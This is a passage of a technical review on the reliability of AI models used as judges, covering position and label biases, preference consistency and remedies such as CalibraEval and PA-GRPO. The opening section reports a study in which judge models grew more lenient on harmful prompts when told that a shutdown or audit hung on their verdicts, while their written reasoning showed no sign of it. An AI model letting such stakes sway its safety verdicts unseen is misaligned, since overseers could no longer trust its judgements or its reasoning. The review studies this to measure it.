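The average effect is much smaller. The paper reports 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge, but the detailed results for HarmBench and WildGuard, a second set of safety prompts, average only 0.3 to 2.6 points across the judges and notes. The leniency occurs mostly on HarmBench, where "unsafe" verdicts became rarer in 30 of 36 combinations of judge, note and type of answer. On WildGuard, they became rarer in 16 combinations and more common in 13.

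Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because DeepSeek-R1-32B ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the paper reports no exact repeats. Besides announcing consequences, the notes told the judge that it was taking part in a safety audit or a deployment decision, which the baseline prompt did not mention. A note that described the audit without consequences would have separated the effect of the consequences from the effect of the audit itself.

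Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and reported finding none in 4,560 judgements. If that is right, reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal this influence. But a count of zero is suspicious, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should sometimes appear in discussions of harmful requests.

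In a pairwise comparison, equal leniency towards both answers would cancel out, like the term c in the apple example. If a note said that only one of the two models faced shutdown, the judge could still favour that model's answer, but the experiment did not test this.

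## When a verdict counts as a preference, and how that differs between domains

When someone says that a judge "preferred" an answer, they may mean only that it chose that answer once. Usually they also mean that it chose the answer for its content, and so would choose it again if the prompt looked different. A developer who uses the verdicts to rank or train AI models needs this stronger claim to be true. The claim requires the judge to have a stable tendency, but not feelings or wishes.

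The argument from verdict to preference has three premises, and each faces an objection.

| Premise | What would support it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is stable | The same answer wins after a swap, a relabelling and a paraphrase, more often than chance would produce | A judge that sees no difference may still have to name a winner |
| The choices fit together | Choices among several answers contain no cycles, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X | A crude rule, such as picking the longer text, also avoids cycles |
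| The choice recurs | The same answer wins under other reasonable prompts, such as one with another role | Another prompt may ask a different question |

A judge can look stable by chance more often than one might expect. A judge that picks at random will choose the same answer in all four combinations of order and label for one pair in eight. Testing each combination with three wordings gives 12 prompts, and the judge would then choose the same answer every time for only one pair in 2,048.

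A failed test doesn't prove that there is no preference, either. The judge in the apple example prefers lemon juice, but its verdicts follow the order of the options because its bias towards the first slot and that slot's label is stronger.

The objection to recurrence depends partly on how "preference" is defined. If a judge picks lemon juice by default and salted water when told to be a strict reviewer, it may have two stable preferences, each tied to a role. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so a claim about what a judge prefers should include the range of prompts tested.

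A judge may satisfy all three premises and still have a bad preference. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would do so in either order, under any label and probably under most prompts, and its choices would not form cycles.

### Near-equal scores and clear winners

A forced choice produces a winner whether or not the judge detects a difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested this by having two OpenAI judges compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times and score each answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10. Within a pair, the average scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet the judges gave the most common verdict for a pair in about 86% of trials on average, and in all 50 trials for roughly three pairs in ten.

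The paper's data fit a milder conclusion better than its claim that forced choices amplify differences that don't exist. The statistical test behind the claim checked whether one AI model's answers scored higher than the other's across all 29 questions, and they didn't. The two answers to a particular question could still have differed. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores should have a standard error of about 0.12. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 0.1, and both judges' average gaps were larger. The scores were also crowded near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

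These judges may therefore have had real but slight preferences. The design also seems to have allowed ties, since GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie on three questions where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. Whether or not ties are allowed, repeating a comparison makes the direction of a preference more certain but reveals little about its size, because a judge that picks the same winner 50 times out of 50 may still rate the two answers as almost equally good.

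When two options are equal, declining to choose is the right response. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) counts picking the less qualified candidate as an "unjustified selection" and failing to pick the clearly better one as an "unjustified abstention", but it gives a screener credit for abstaining between equals. A screener cannot earn that credit if the prompt has no tie option.

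Offering a tie option doesn't settle whether a verdict counts as a preference, because judges use the option so differently. When Zarei and colleagues offered one, DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose it, while GPT-5-mini chose it in 17% to 26% of its verdicts on the same summaries, depending on the layout. A judge that declares no ties may detect a difference in every pair, or it may pick a winner even when it detects none.

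Coarse answers can also hide a difference that the judge detects. In a hiring experiment in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three desirable ones. When asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, the model answered yes for every version every time.

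### Whether the choices form a ranking

A cycle makes it hard to tell which option a judge likes best, because every option in it loses to another. Comparing three options in pairs can produce eight patterns of winners, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

Zarei and colleagues found far fewer cycles. Their four summaries of each article form four groups of three, or 800 groups across the 200 articles. They checked a group only if the judge had named the same winner in both orders for all three of its pairs. Across four judges and two layouts, 2,032 groups met this condition and 13 contained a cycle. Four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had no cycles, and the highest rate in any combination was 1.7%.

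Choices that stay the same when the options are swapped are largely consistent with each other, but only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups, depending on the judge and layout, consisted entirely of such choices. Those groups probably had the clearest differences, so the result is weak evidence about the rest, where at least one verdict changed with the order. The smallest samples are also weak evidence, since finding no cycles in 117 groups is compatible with a true cycle rate of about 2.5%.

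### Several rankings in one model

Cycles can arise even if every single choice follows a sensible ranking. Add honey water to the two methods for keeping apples white, and suppose a model draws on one of three rankings at random each time it answers:

- lemon juice, salted water, honey water
- salted water, honey water, lemon juice
- honey water, lemon juice, salted water

Lemon juice beats salted water in two of the three rankings, salted water beats honey water in two, and honey water beats lemon juice in two. Over many runs, the model would prefer each method to the next two times in three, so its preferences would form a circle. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 for groups of voters.

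*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies the idea to seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders under four prompts, two of which assigned a role. The options were labelled with random letters.

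The researchers first tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. Under such a ranking, a model that picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule even though it isn't a cycle. The models broke the rule more often, or by more, than simulated choices from a single ranking did, even when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

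They then fitted a model with up to five rankings:

P(judge picks i over j) = Σ w_k · [n_k / 2 + (1 − n_k) / (1 + e^(s_jk − s_ik))]

Here w_k is how often the judge uses ranking k, s_ik is the score of item i in that ranking, and n_k is how often the judge chooses uniformly at random instead of following it. With a single ranking and n_k = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

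The researchers counted the rankings with a measure that equals 1 if a judge always uses the same ranking and 2 if it divides its choices equally between two. For the car dilemmas, the measure ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for choices collected from people. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the most common human ranking.

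A model that gives several different rankings does not necessarily hold several sets of values, because multiple rankings also appeared on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which looks like unreliable knowledge of Denver's population.

The evidence that these rankings exist inside the models has some gaps. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, which makes an estimate of 4.9 rankings doubtful. The fitted model has no term for the prompt or the order, so some of the "rankings" may be the effect of telling a language model that it is a comedian.

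The labels are a more serious problem. The procedure draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every prompt and both orders. Suppose a model favours the letter A, and lemon juice happens to be "A" against salted water but "Q" against honey water. The label preference then helps lemon juice in only the first comparison, so the model's choices can break the rule even if it ranks the three methods consistently. Random letters stop a label preference from favouring any one item overall, but the preference can still make the choices look inconsistent. The researchers ran no separate control for this.

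If the finding holds, it weakens the case for the common practice of reporting preferences as averages over many runs. The average may be very stable even when the single answer a user sees comes from a ranking that the model uses only a quarter of the time.

### Preferences among numbers and names

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied choices with no right answer. The items were 200 whole numbers below 1,000, 200 common first names and 199 invented city names. For each kind of item, a model judged 200 pairs in both orders, using 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" The table shows the percentage of the time that the item with each feature won.

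| Model | Larger number | Name more popular for babies in 2020 | Number listed first | Name listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 72 | 59 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 75 | 50 | 51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 65 | 63 | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 76 | 67 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 72 | 75 | 57 | 57 |

All five models favoured larger numbers and recently popular names. Every pair appeared in both orders, so position can't explain these tendencies, and they held on average over 50 wordings. This makes them some of the better candidates for real preferences.

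Position still strongly affected the choices of Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked the name listed first 82% of the time. In *BayesJudge*, the same model strongly favoured the second summary, so the direction of its position bias seems to depend on the task or the prompt.

Some of the 50 questions changed the choices in ways that make sense. When asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed alphabetical or numerical order, which is a reasonable reading of the question but has nothing to do with preference. Other shifts have no obvious cause. For example, "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was sometimes an outlier, although it almost restates the original question.

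Blumer and colleagues also measured how closely the choices fit a single ranking, using an earlier set of comparisons that covered every possible pair. They calculated the smallest share of choices they would have to reverse to remove every inconsistency. A judge that always picked the first option would score 50%, because each pair appears in both orders. When the majority choice across the 50 questions decided each comparison, the share was 7% for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers.

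Results varied much more between individual questions about numbers. When the question was "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", about a third of the choices did not fit a consistent order, compared with only 0.2% for "which one would you put first?" The most consistent choices in the study therefore came from the question least related to preference. A lack of cycles shows that a judge is following some consistent rule, but identifying that rule takes further tests, such as pairs that differ in only one feature.

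### Hiring

Hiring differs from names and numbers because an experimenter can build a pair in which one candidate is known to be stronger. Roy and colleagues wrote a résumé with all the required qualifications for each of 14 jobs, then made weaker versions by removing some of these qualifications and stronger ones by adding desirable extras. Fifteen specialists reviewed the pairs and agreed with the intended ranking 81% of the time on average. Four open-weight models compared résumés in both orders and could declare a tie.

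All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second. The reported difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Both models chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that résumé came first. Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker candidate was more likely to win in that order, but this doesn't follow, because some of the remaining verdicts may have been ties. When the models chose from four résumés, they also picked the strongest candidate most often when that résumé came last.

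In hiring, the applicant's name acts as a label, but not a neutral one. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, had 22 models choose between CVs matched by profession and showed each pair twice with the names swapped, which separates the effect of the name from that of the CV. Roy and colleagues instead changed the names on single résumés and found no significant difference in scores between surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and the gaps ran in both directions, so they are evidence of instability more than of prejudice.

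The order of the options can affect verdicts as much as the biases a study is designed to detect. Roy and colleagues cite a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which ties and order preferences were comparable to the demographic effects.

### Emergency department plans

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems...*, tested whether a model's choices could guide the running of a hospital emergency department. Each of 11 plans gave the average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. More hours generally meant shorter waits, so no plan was better than another on both. Two sizes of Qwen3.5 compared the plans in the role of a patient, a physician or an operations manager.

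The analysis uses a version of the logit model for the apple answers:

logit P(judge picks the plan with the shorter wait) = u·(waiting time saved) − v·(extra hours) + g·z

Here z is +1 if that plan comes first and −1 if it comes second. The first two terms together correspond to d, the judge's preference, and g measures the combined effect of position and label, since the first plan was always "Option 1". A hospital could then use the ratio u / (u + v), which is the weight on waiting time, to choose a plan.

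That weight is meaningful only if waiting time and hours drive the choices, so the researchers estimated the model on 24 pairs of plans and tested it on the other 31.

| Judge and role | Same plan chosen in both orders | Clearly better plan chosen | Waiting time and hours improved prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 26% | 7 of 10 | Not clearly |
| 9B, physician | 19% | 9 of 10 | Not clearly |
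| 9B, operations | 23% | 8 of 10 | Not clearly |
| 27B, patient | 35% | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| 27B, physician | 29% | 10 of 10 | Not clearly |
| 27B, operations | 61% | 10 of 10 | Yes |

Always predicting "Option 1" was right for 85% to 90% of the smaller model's new choices, and adding the waiting times and hours changed none of those predictions. The third column comes from extra pairs in which one plan had both a shorter wait and fewer hours. The smaller model chose the worse plan six times in 30, always when that plan came first.

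The larger model never made this mistake, but in two of its three roles it still reversed on about two-thirds of the ordinary pairs. Passing a test with an obvious answer is therefore poor evidence of a preference when the options involve a trade-off. Chance explains some of the reversals, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and changed 10% to 25% of their choices when the identical prompt was repeated. But chance can't explain a judge picking the same plan only 19% of the time, because random choices would match 50% of the time.

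Small errors in the weight can change the decision. For the larger model in the role of operations manager, one estimate of the weight was 0.645 and another was 0.662. The lower estimate leads to a plan with 48 opening hours a week, and the higher one to a plan with 56.

### Comparing the domains

The table sets these results beside earlier ones on questions with correct answers, student essays and the self-driving car dilemmas of Oh and Demberg.

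| Domain | What the models compared | Was there a right answer? | Size of the presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and reasoning questions (Satla and Nagaraj) | Several answers to one question | For most questions | A new order changed about 1 to 17 points more answers than an exact repeat, and new labels 1 to 12 |
| Writing assessment (Brocai and Becker) | Two student essays | Human grades | Reversals on 22–81% of close pairs and 5–47% of distant ones |
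| Hiring (Roy and colleagues) | Two résumés | Yes, by design | The stronger candidate won "58%" and "45%" more often in second place, for two of four models |
| Moral dilemmas (Oh and Demberg) | Two possible outcomes of a crash | No | Swapping the cases changed 19–78% of choices, and exchanging their numbers 10–65% |
| Healthcare operations (Boresta and colleagues) | Two emergency department plans | Only if one plan was better on both measures | Reversals on 39–81% of pairs |

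The last column of the table can't establish that models are steadiest on facts and least steady on trade-offs, because the rows differ in more than domain. No two rows use the same set of models, and the hospital study used only two, both compressed to run on local hardware and with their reasoning mode off. The hiring prompt allowed ties, which reduces reversals, while the essay and hospital prompts did not. Only the first row subtracts the changes that an exact repeat of the prompt would produce. The closeness of the options also matters, and nobody has measured whether two hospital plans are as close as two essays.

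*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* offers a fairer comparison because it tests the same models on different tasks under one design. The table below shows how far each model's choices broke the rule for a single ranking, beyond what chance would produce, with the prompt and order held fixed. The figures are average shortfalls in percentage points, so zero would mean that one ranking explains all the choices.

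| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | not given | 1.7 | 0.0 |

All seven models were less consistent about whom to sacrifice than about which city is larger or which joke is funnier. But models aren't always more consistent when a question has a right answer. Five of the six models with figures for both tasks were less consistent about half-lives than about jokes. Consistency seems to depend on whether the model has firm grounds for choosing, and few models are likely to know the half-lives of obscure isotopes. Label preferences may also have inflated these figures, probably most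 in the tasks where the models had the weakest grounds for choosing.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also compares domains within one design, but with only two to four questions of each kind. On knowledge questions, both judges departed from their majority verdict in under 5% of trials. GPT-4o-mini was the more consistent judge on ethics, where it departed in 0% of trials against 27% for GPT-4.1-mini, and on reasoning, where it departed in 11% against 32%. On coding it was less consistent, at 39% against 22%. With so few questions, these gaps could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that verdicts in a given domain are equally consistent for every judge.

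## What reduces these effects

A remedy may remove one presentation effect and leave another, or make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. The table lists the main remedies and how many times each one requires the judge to run per pair.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves | Calls per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore order and labels | Little, and not reliably | Most of both effects | 1 |
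| Unusual labels | Some label effects | Position effects, which may grow | 1 |
| Both orders, averaged | Position and label effects together | Wording effects | 2 |
| Tie option and written notes | Order disagreement | Many pairs with no winner | 4 |
| CalibraEval | Part of both effects | Wording effects | 1, plus 2 more for each pair used to fit it |
| Training on both orders | Position and label effects together | Sensitivity to layouts not used in training | 1 after training |
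| Every combination, with repeats | Position, label and tested wording effects | Wordings nobody tried | 16 in the example below |

### Instructions and unusual labels

Asking the judge to be fair is the simplest remedy, but it helped little in two studies. Li and colleagues told six judges to avoid position bias, favour no option label and be as objective as possible. They varied the order and letters of the options in each pair and measured how well the verdicts agreed, using Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 when the verdicts always match. With the instruction, average kappa fell for five of the judges, with the largest drop for Qwen-14B, from 28.7 to 15.9. It rose only for Llama 3.1 8B, by less than a point. Most of the position effect also remained when Allouah and colleagues told shopping agents to ignore position.

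Brucks and Toubia tried giving the model information about the order of the options instead of an instruction. People often list the more important item first, so a model that favours the first option may be following a pattern in its training text. If so, telling it that the order is random should weaken the effect. In their second study, they asked GPT-4 which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. They told it in some prompts that the user had randomised the order and labels, in others that the user had chosen them, and in the rest neither.

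The statements about the order of the options made almost no difference in 64,311 usable answers. GPT-4 chose the first option 63.8% of the time when told that the order was random and 65.0% when told that the user had chosen it. Its preference for the letter B also varied little, from 66.0% to 67.3%. However, both statements made Llama 3.1 favour the second option, and more strongly than it had favoured the first without them.

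In Brucks and Toubia's first study, using symbols as labels weakened GPT-4's label effect but strengthened its position effect, and it reduced neither effect in Llama 3.1. Anyone who changes the labels therefore still needs to run each comparison in both orders.

### Averaging over prompts

Averaging judgements cancels out a preference for the first slot if each answer appears equally often in each slot and under each label, because the preference then helps both answers equally.

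Brucks and Toubia recommend taking the majority answer across all 32 prompts of their first study. Because the sets of items were random, "Set 2" and "Set 3" should each win about half the time. With the most biased single prompts, Set 2 won every time. Across all 32 prompts, GPT-4 chose it 50.01% of the time and Llama 3.1 chose it 50.06% of the time. The paper presents these figures as results of the majority vote, but a share of 180 majority votes can't equal 50.01%. GPT-4's figure is more likely the share of its 5,447 individual answers that chose Set 2.

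A judge that ignored the content and always picked the first option would also score 50% on this test. The result therefore shows that the biases cancel, but not that the remaining verdicts are good. Brucks and Toubia similarly note that coin flips are unbiased but useless. In a further experiment with single words, they used a rough measure of similarity as the correct answer, and the combined answers were also more accurate.

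Averaging verdicts over both answer orders doesn't make any single verdict reliable. If a judge always picks the first answer, the average correctly shows no preference between the two, but the judge will still pick whichever answer comes first in any single run.

When probabilities are available, averaging the logits from the two orders recovers the judge's preference, while averaging the probabilities pulls the estimate towards 0.5. Without its label effect, the judge in the apple example would give lemon juice a probability of 0.77 in the first slot and 0.40 in the second. The average probability is 0.585, and the average logit corresponds to a probability of 0.60.

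With two prompts, the average logit and the average probability always favour the same answer, but with more prompts they can favour different ones. If four prompts give logits of 5, −1, −1 and −1 for lemon juice, the average logit is 0.5, which favours lemon juice, but the average probability is 0.45, which favours salted water. One extreme logit can dominate the average, so it helps to look at the separate results first. DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, estimates the order effect in a separate step before using human judgements to correct the scores.

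Many users see only a judge's verdicts, and a common rule is to declare a tie when the verdicts from the two orders differ. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026; not the study by Shi and colleagues with the same main title) found that this rule raised Gemini Flash's score by 4.7 percentage points. Three other judges gained 0.7 to 3.0 points, which could be chance. On the misleading pairs of LLMBar, the rule lowered every judge's score by 3 to 13 points. Each of those pairs has a correct answer, so a judge that reverses its verdict is right in one of the two orders, but a tie is always wrong.

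When a judge chooses from more than two options, such as five possible scores for a single answer, two orders cannot put every option in every position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses a set of orders that places every score in every position equally often, and also tries random orders as a substitute that takes less compute.

### Allowing ties and asking for notes

Adding a tie option on its own often increases order disagreement, even though the option is meant to stop position from deciding close pairs. When Zarei and colleagues added one to their ordinary question about which summary the judge preferred, total order disagreement rose in six of eight settings. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, although the model almost never declared a tie.

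They then had the judges compare the summaries separately on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Using this method, they tested all four combinations of including or omitting a tie option and written notes. The judge wrote its notes on each summary alone, without naming a winner, and then saw the same notes in both orders, so the notes could not depend on the order. The table shows, as percentages, the total order disagreement for each combination and how often the judge named the same winner, or a tie, in both orders when it had both the tie option and the notes.

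| Judge and layout | Neither | Ties only | Notes only | Both | Same winner twice (both) | Tie twice (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 73.8 | 44.7 | 61.6 | 36.0 | 13.4 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 82.2 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 40.3 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 14.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 49.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 27.8 | 13.2 | 59.1 |
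| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 32.8 | 19.1 | 40.9 | 11.4 | 25.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 34.1 | 21.8 | 39.2 | 12.1 | 23.6 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 40.3 | 35.6 | 45.1 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 37.5 | 48.0 | 30.9 | 13.0 | 29.2 | 57.8 |

Combining ties and notes lowered order disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, compared with judging each criterion separately without either. Disagreement started unusually high, because that baseline was less stable than the ordinary question in seven settings. Compared with the ordinary question without ties, the full method lowered disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven settings but raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

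Much of the reduction in disagreement from adding a tie option comes from the model abstaining. When GPT-5-mini had notes and saw the article first, the option lowered disagreement from 26.7% to 18.2%, but it also lowered the share of comparisons with the same winner in both orders from 73.3% to 14.9%. Most of the comparisons that became ties had already been consistent.

Abstentions may not fully explain why reversals fall when ties are allowed. Among comparisons where GPT-OSS-120b named a winner in both orders, the tie option cut reversals from about 40% to 10%. But the judge had probably called the closest comparisons ties, leaving the easier ones, so this doesn't prove that position had less influence on any particular pair. GPT-4o-mini still reversed 42% to 51% of the time when it named a winner in both orders.

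The ties were also concentrated where the summaries differed least. With both changes, median disagreement was 4.0% for fluency and 42.7% for informativeness, which requires the judge to decide which facts matter. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they could not check whether the ties were correct. The method takes four calls per pair, two for the notes and two for the comparisons, while an ordinary swap test takes two.

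### Correcting the probabilities with CalibraEval

CalibraEval, a method by Li and colleagues, learns to calibrate a judge's probabilities. It needs access to those probabilities but not to the correct answers.

1. Run a sample of pairs with three prompts each: the base prompt, the reordered one and the swapped one. Record the probability of the letter A each time, as a share of the total for A and B. In the original apple example, which includes a label effect, these are 0.82, 0.48 and 0.67.
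2. Look for a function g that turns each observed probability into a corrected one. A names lemon juice in the base and reordered prompts, so their corrected values should be equal. It names salted water in the swapped prompt, so the corrected values for the base and swapped prompts should add up to 1.
3. Add a reward for keeping those last two values apart. Without it, a function that always returned 0.5 would satisfy both conditions perfectly.
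4. Require that g never falls as the observed probability rises, and adjust it by small steps until the total error stops shrinking.
5. Join the fitted points into a continuous curve, and apply it to the judge's output for new pairs.

The curve effectively moves the threshold for choosing A. If it maps 0.75 to 0.5, A wins only if the judge gives it a probability above 0.75.

The method is limited because g can't decrease and depends only on the probability, not on where A stood. For the apple pair, g(0.48) and g(0.82) should be equal. Since 0.67 lies between 0.48 and 0.82, g(0.67) must have the same value, and only 0.5 meets both conditions. When the position effect is strong, CalibraEval's correction is therefore a compromise.

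The table gives the average kappa over three collections of pairs.

| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.1 | 25.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.6 | 24.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 15.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7 | 35.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.5 |

Every judge became more consistent, but GPT-4o barely changed and the weaker judges stayed far from consistent. On one collection, GPT-3.5's accuracy also rose from 65.3% to 67.1%. Its kappa on that collection rose from 20.1 to 26.8 with only the label condition, to 27.4 with only the position condition, and to 32.0 with both.

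In these tests, Li and colleagues fitted the curve on all the pairs they then judged, but they report that fitting it on a 10% sample kept most of the benefit for GPT-3.5. With 1,000 pairs, that would take 1,200 calls (300 for the sample and 900 for the rest), compared with 2,000 to run every pair in both orders.

CalibraEval did less well in a later comparison, reported by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. They fitted it on small samples and tested three models on four sets of pairs. CalibraEval made verdicts more consistent in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and set. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency fell from 34.8% to 15.7% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers.

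### Training on both orders

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues propose training the judge itself with reinforcement learning. They start from GRPO, which samples several answers from a model to the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

Ordinary GRPO can leave a position effect uncorrected. Suppose a judge answers eight times in each order and always picks the first slot, so its answers are all right in one order and all wrong in the other. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for that order. Every score equals its average, so the model learns nothing. The new version, PA-GRPO, compares all 16 scores with a single average, which puts the right answers above it and the wrong ones below. It also adds a point when paired answers from the two orders choose the same text and subtracts one when they don't.

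On the MT-Bench pairs, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer in both orders 25.2% of the time before training, 80.6% after ordinary GRPO and 88.0% after PA-GRPO. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.4%, 90.6% and 91.6%. Ordinary GRPO also used both orders, so most of the gain came from training the model to judge pairs. Before training, Llama was right on only 35% of JudgeBench verdicts, while always choosing the same slot would score 50%. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, so part of its improvement may come from learning the answer format.

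Training always changed the order of the answers and their labels together, so the first answer was always labelled A. The researchers then tested the trained Llama with each change separately. The table shows how often the model kept its choice.

| Pairs | Labels only | Order only | Order and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
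| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |

On JudgeBench, the remaining problem was mostly position. On PreferenceBench, the judge appeared consistent in the ordinary swap test but changed its choice on about a third of pairs when only the labels or only the order changed. Both of these tests include prompts in which B comes before A, a layout absent from its training. The judge may have learnt to handle the two layouts it was trained on without learning to ignore labels and order in general. The paper doesn't report separate results for labels and order in the untrained model, so the effect of training on each is unknown.

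After training, each verdict needs only one call. But training requires access to the model's weights and a supply of pairs in which the better answer is known, and each pair takes 16 answers every time it is used.

### When one measure improves and another doesn't

How well a remedy appears to work can depend on what a study measures. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok and colleagues compared remedies on multiple-choice questions using 41 open-weight model versions. They separately measured the two factors of their bias score, the flip rate (how often answers change with the order of the options) and the skew (how unevenly the changing answers fall across the option letters).

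One remedy, PriDe, estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out. The other, the reversal product, takes each option's probability in one order and in the exact reverse, multiplies the two, and picks the option with the largest product. The table shows average results for questions with at least three options. The accuracy gap is how far accuracy varies with the letter of the correct answer. Rank changes are the share of pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order of the options.

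| Measure | No remedy | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Change in skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy gap, points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Rank changes | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy, points | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in consistently wrong answers, points | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

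PriDe and the reversal product reduce the accuracy gap by about the same amount, but PriDe does not change the flip rate. The reversal product makes answers more consistent, but the share of questions that get the same wrong answer in every order rises by more than accuracy does.

With two options, there are only two orders, each the reverse of the other, and multiplying the probabilities from both favours the same answer as averaging the logits. The winner is the same whichever order comes first, so the flip rate is zero by construction and can't show whether this remedy improves a pairwise judge. A user needs pairs with known answers to find out.

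Some newer models may have little order effect left to remove. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 questions in four orders and repeated one order exactly. GPT-6.1-Sol changed 1.6% of its answers with a new order and 1.7% with an exact repeat. GPT-5.6-Terra changed 6.7% and 6.2%, and GPT-6-Luna changed 21.0% and 16.8%. Only GPT-6-Luna changed clearly more answers with a new order. The questions had correct answers, so the models may still depend more on order when they compare two similar texts.

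### A protocol for one pair

A single pair can be tested with two orders, two ways of labelling the options and two wordings, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts, or 16 calls if each prompt is run twice. Each call should start a new conversation, so that earlier verdicts aren't in the judge's context. Both wordings should express the same question, and it helps to have someone else check that they do.

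Suppose the labels are "Article 14" and "Article 52", and the wordings are "Which article is better?" and "Which is the stronger article?" The prompts don't allow ties. The invented results in the table show how many of the two runs lemon juice won.

| Lemon juice's slot and label | "Better" | "Stronger" |
|---|---|---|
| First, Article 14 | 2 | 2 |
| First, Article 52 | 2 | 2 |
| Second, Article 14 | 2 | 1 |
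| Second, Article 52 | 0 | 1 |

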